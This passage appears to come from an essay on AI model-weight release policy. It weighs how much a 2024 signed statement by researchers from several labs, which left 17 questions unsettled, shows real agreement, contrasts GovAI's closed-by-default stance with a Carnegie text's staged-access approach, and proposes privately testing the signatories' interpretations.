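A signed statement can show considered agreement in a way that none of the surveys can, because the signatories had days to object to the wording before signing, while a survey respondent may tick "agree" after a few seconds' thought. The statement is therefore good evidence that a Meta policy director and an Anthropic researcher could both accept that some models should stay restricted. They signed as individuals, though, and did not commit their employers to anything.

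A weakness of shared texts is that people can agree on wording vague enough to suit everyone. The first point doesn't specify which models need restricting. The signatories also listed 17 questions they had not settled, beginning with how much publishing the weights affects a model's benefits and harms, which is close to the central question of this dispute. They added that nobody could easily tell how often the theoretical safety advantages of closed models hold up in practice.

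The fifth point shows how quickly such a text can become outdated. The signatories called it tentative even in 2024, because methods for assessing a model's overall effects were immature. Since then, Z.ai has published GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks on a browser. Nobody appears to have asked the 18 signatories whether they still endorse the point.

GovAI's statement and the Carnegie text are both conditional, but they start from different defaults. GovAI's statement would have a company keep a powerful model closed until it can show that publishing is safe enough. In the Carnegie text, Bateman and colleagues accept a wide range of open and closed strategies for the technology of 2024, and would add delays or staged access for models with particularly worrying abilities. Supporters of either position would publish a plainly safe model and withhold a plainly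 dangerous one, but they could disagree about a model whose test results are inconclusive. Such results are common while testing methods are poor.

The signatories may also interpret their own text differently from one another. An organiser could check by giving each of them the test results for a dozen real models and asking, in private, which ones the text would allow a company to publish. The agreement would be a useful guide to policy if their answers were similar, but widely different answers would mean that they had agreed on the wording and not on which models are safe to publish.
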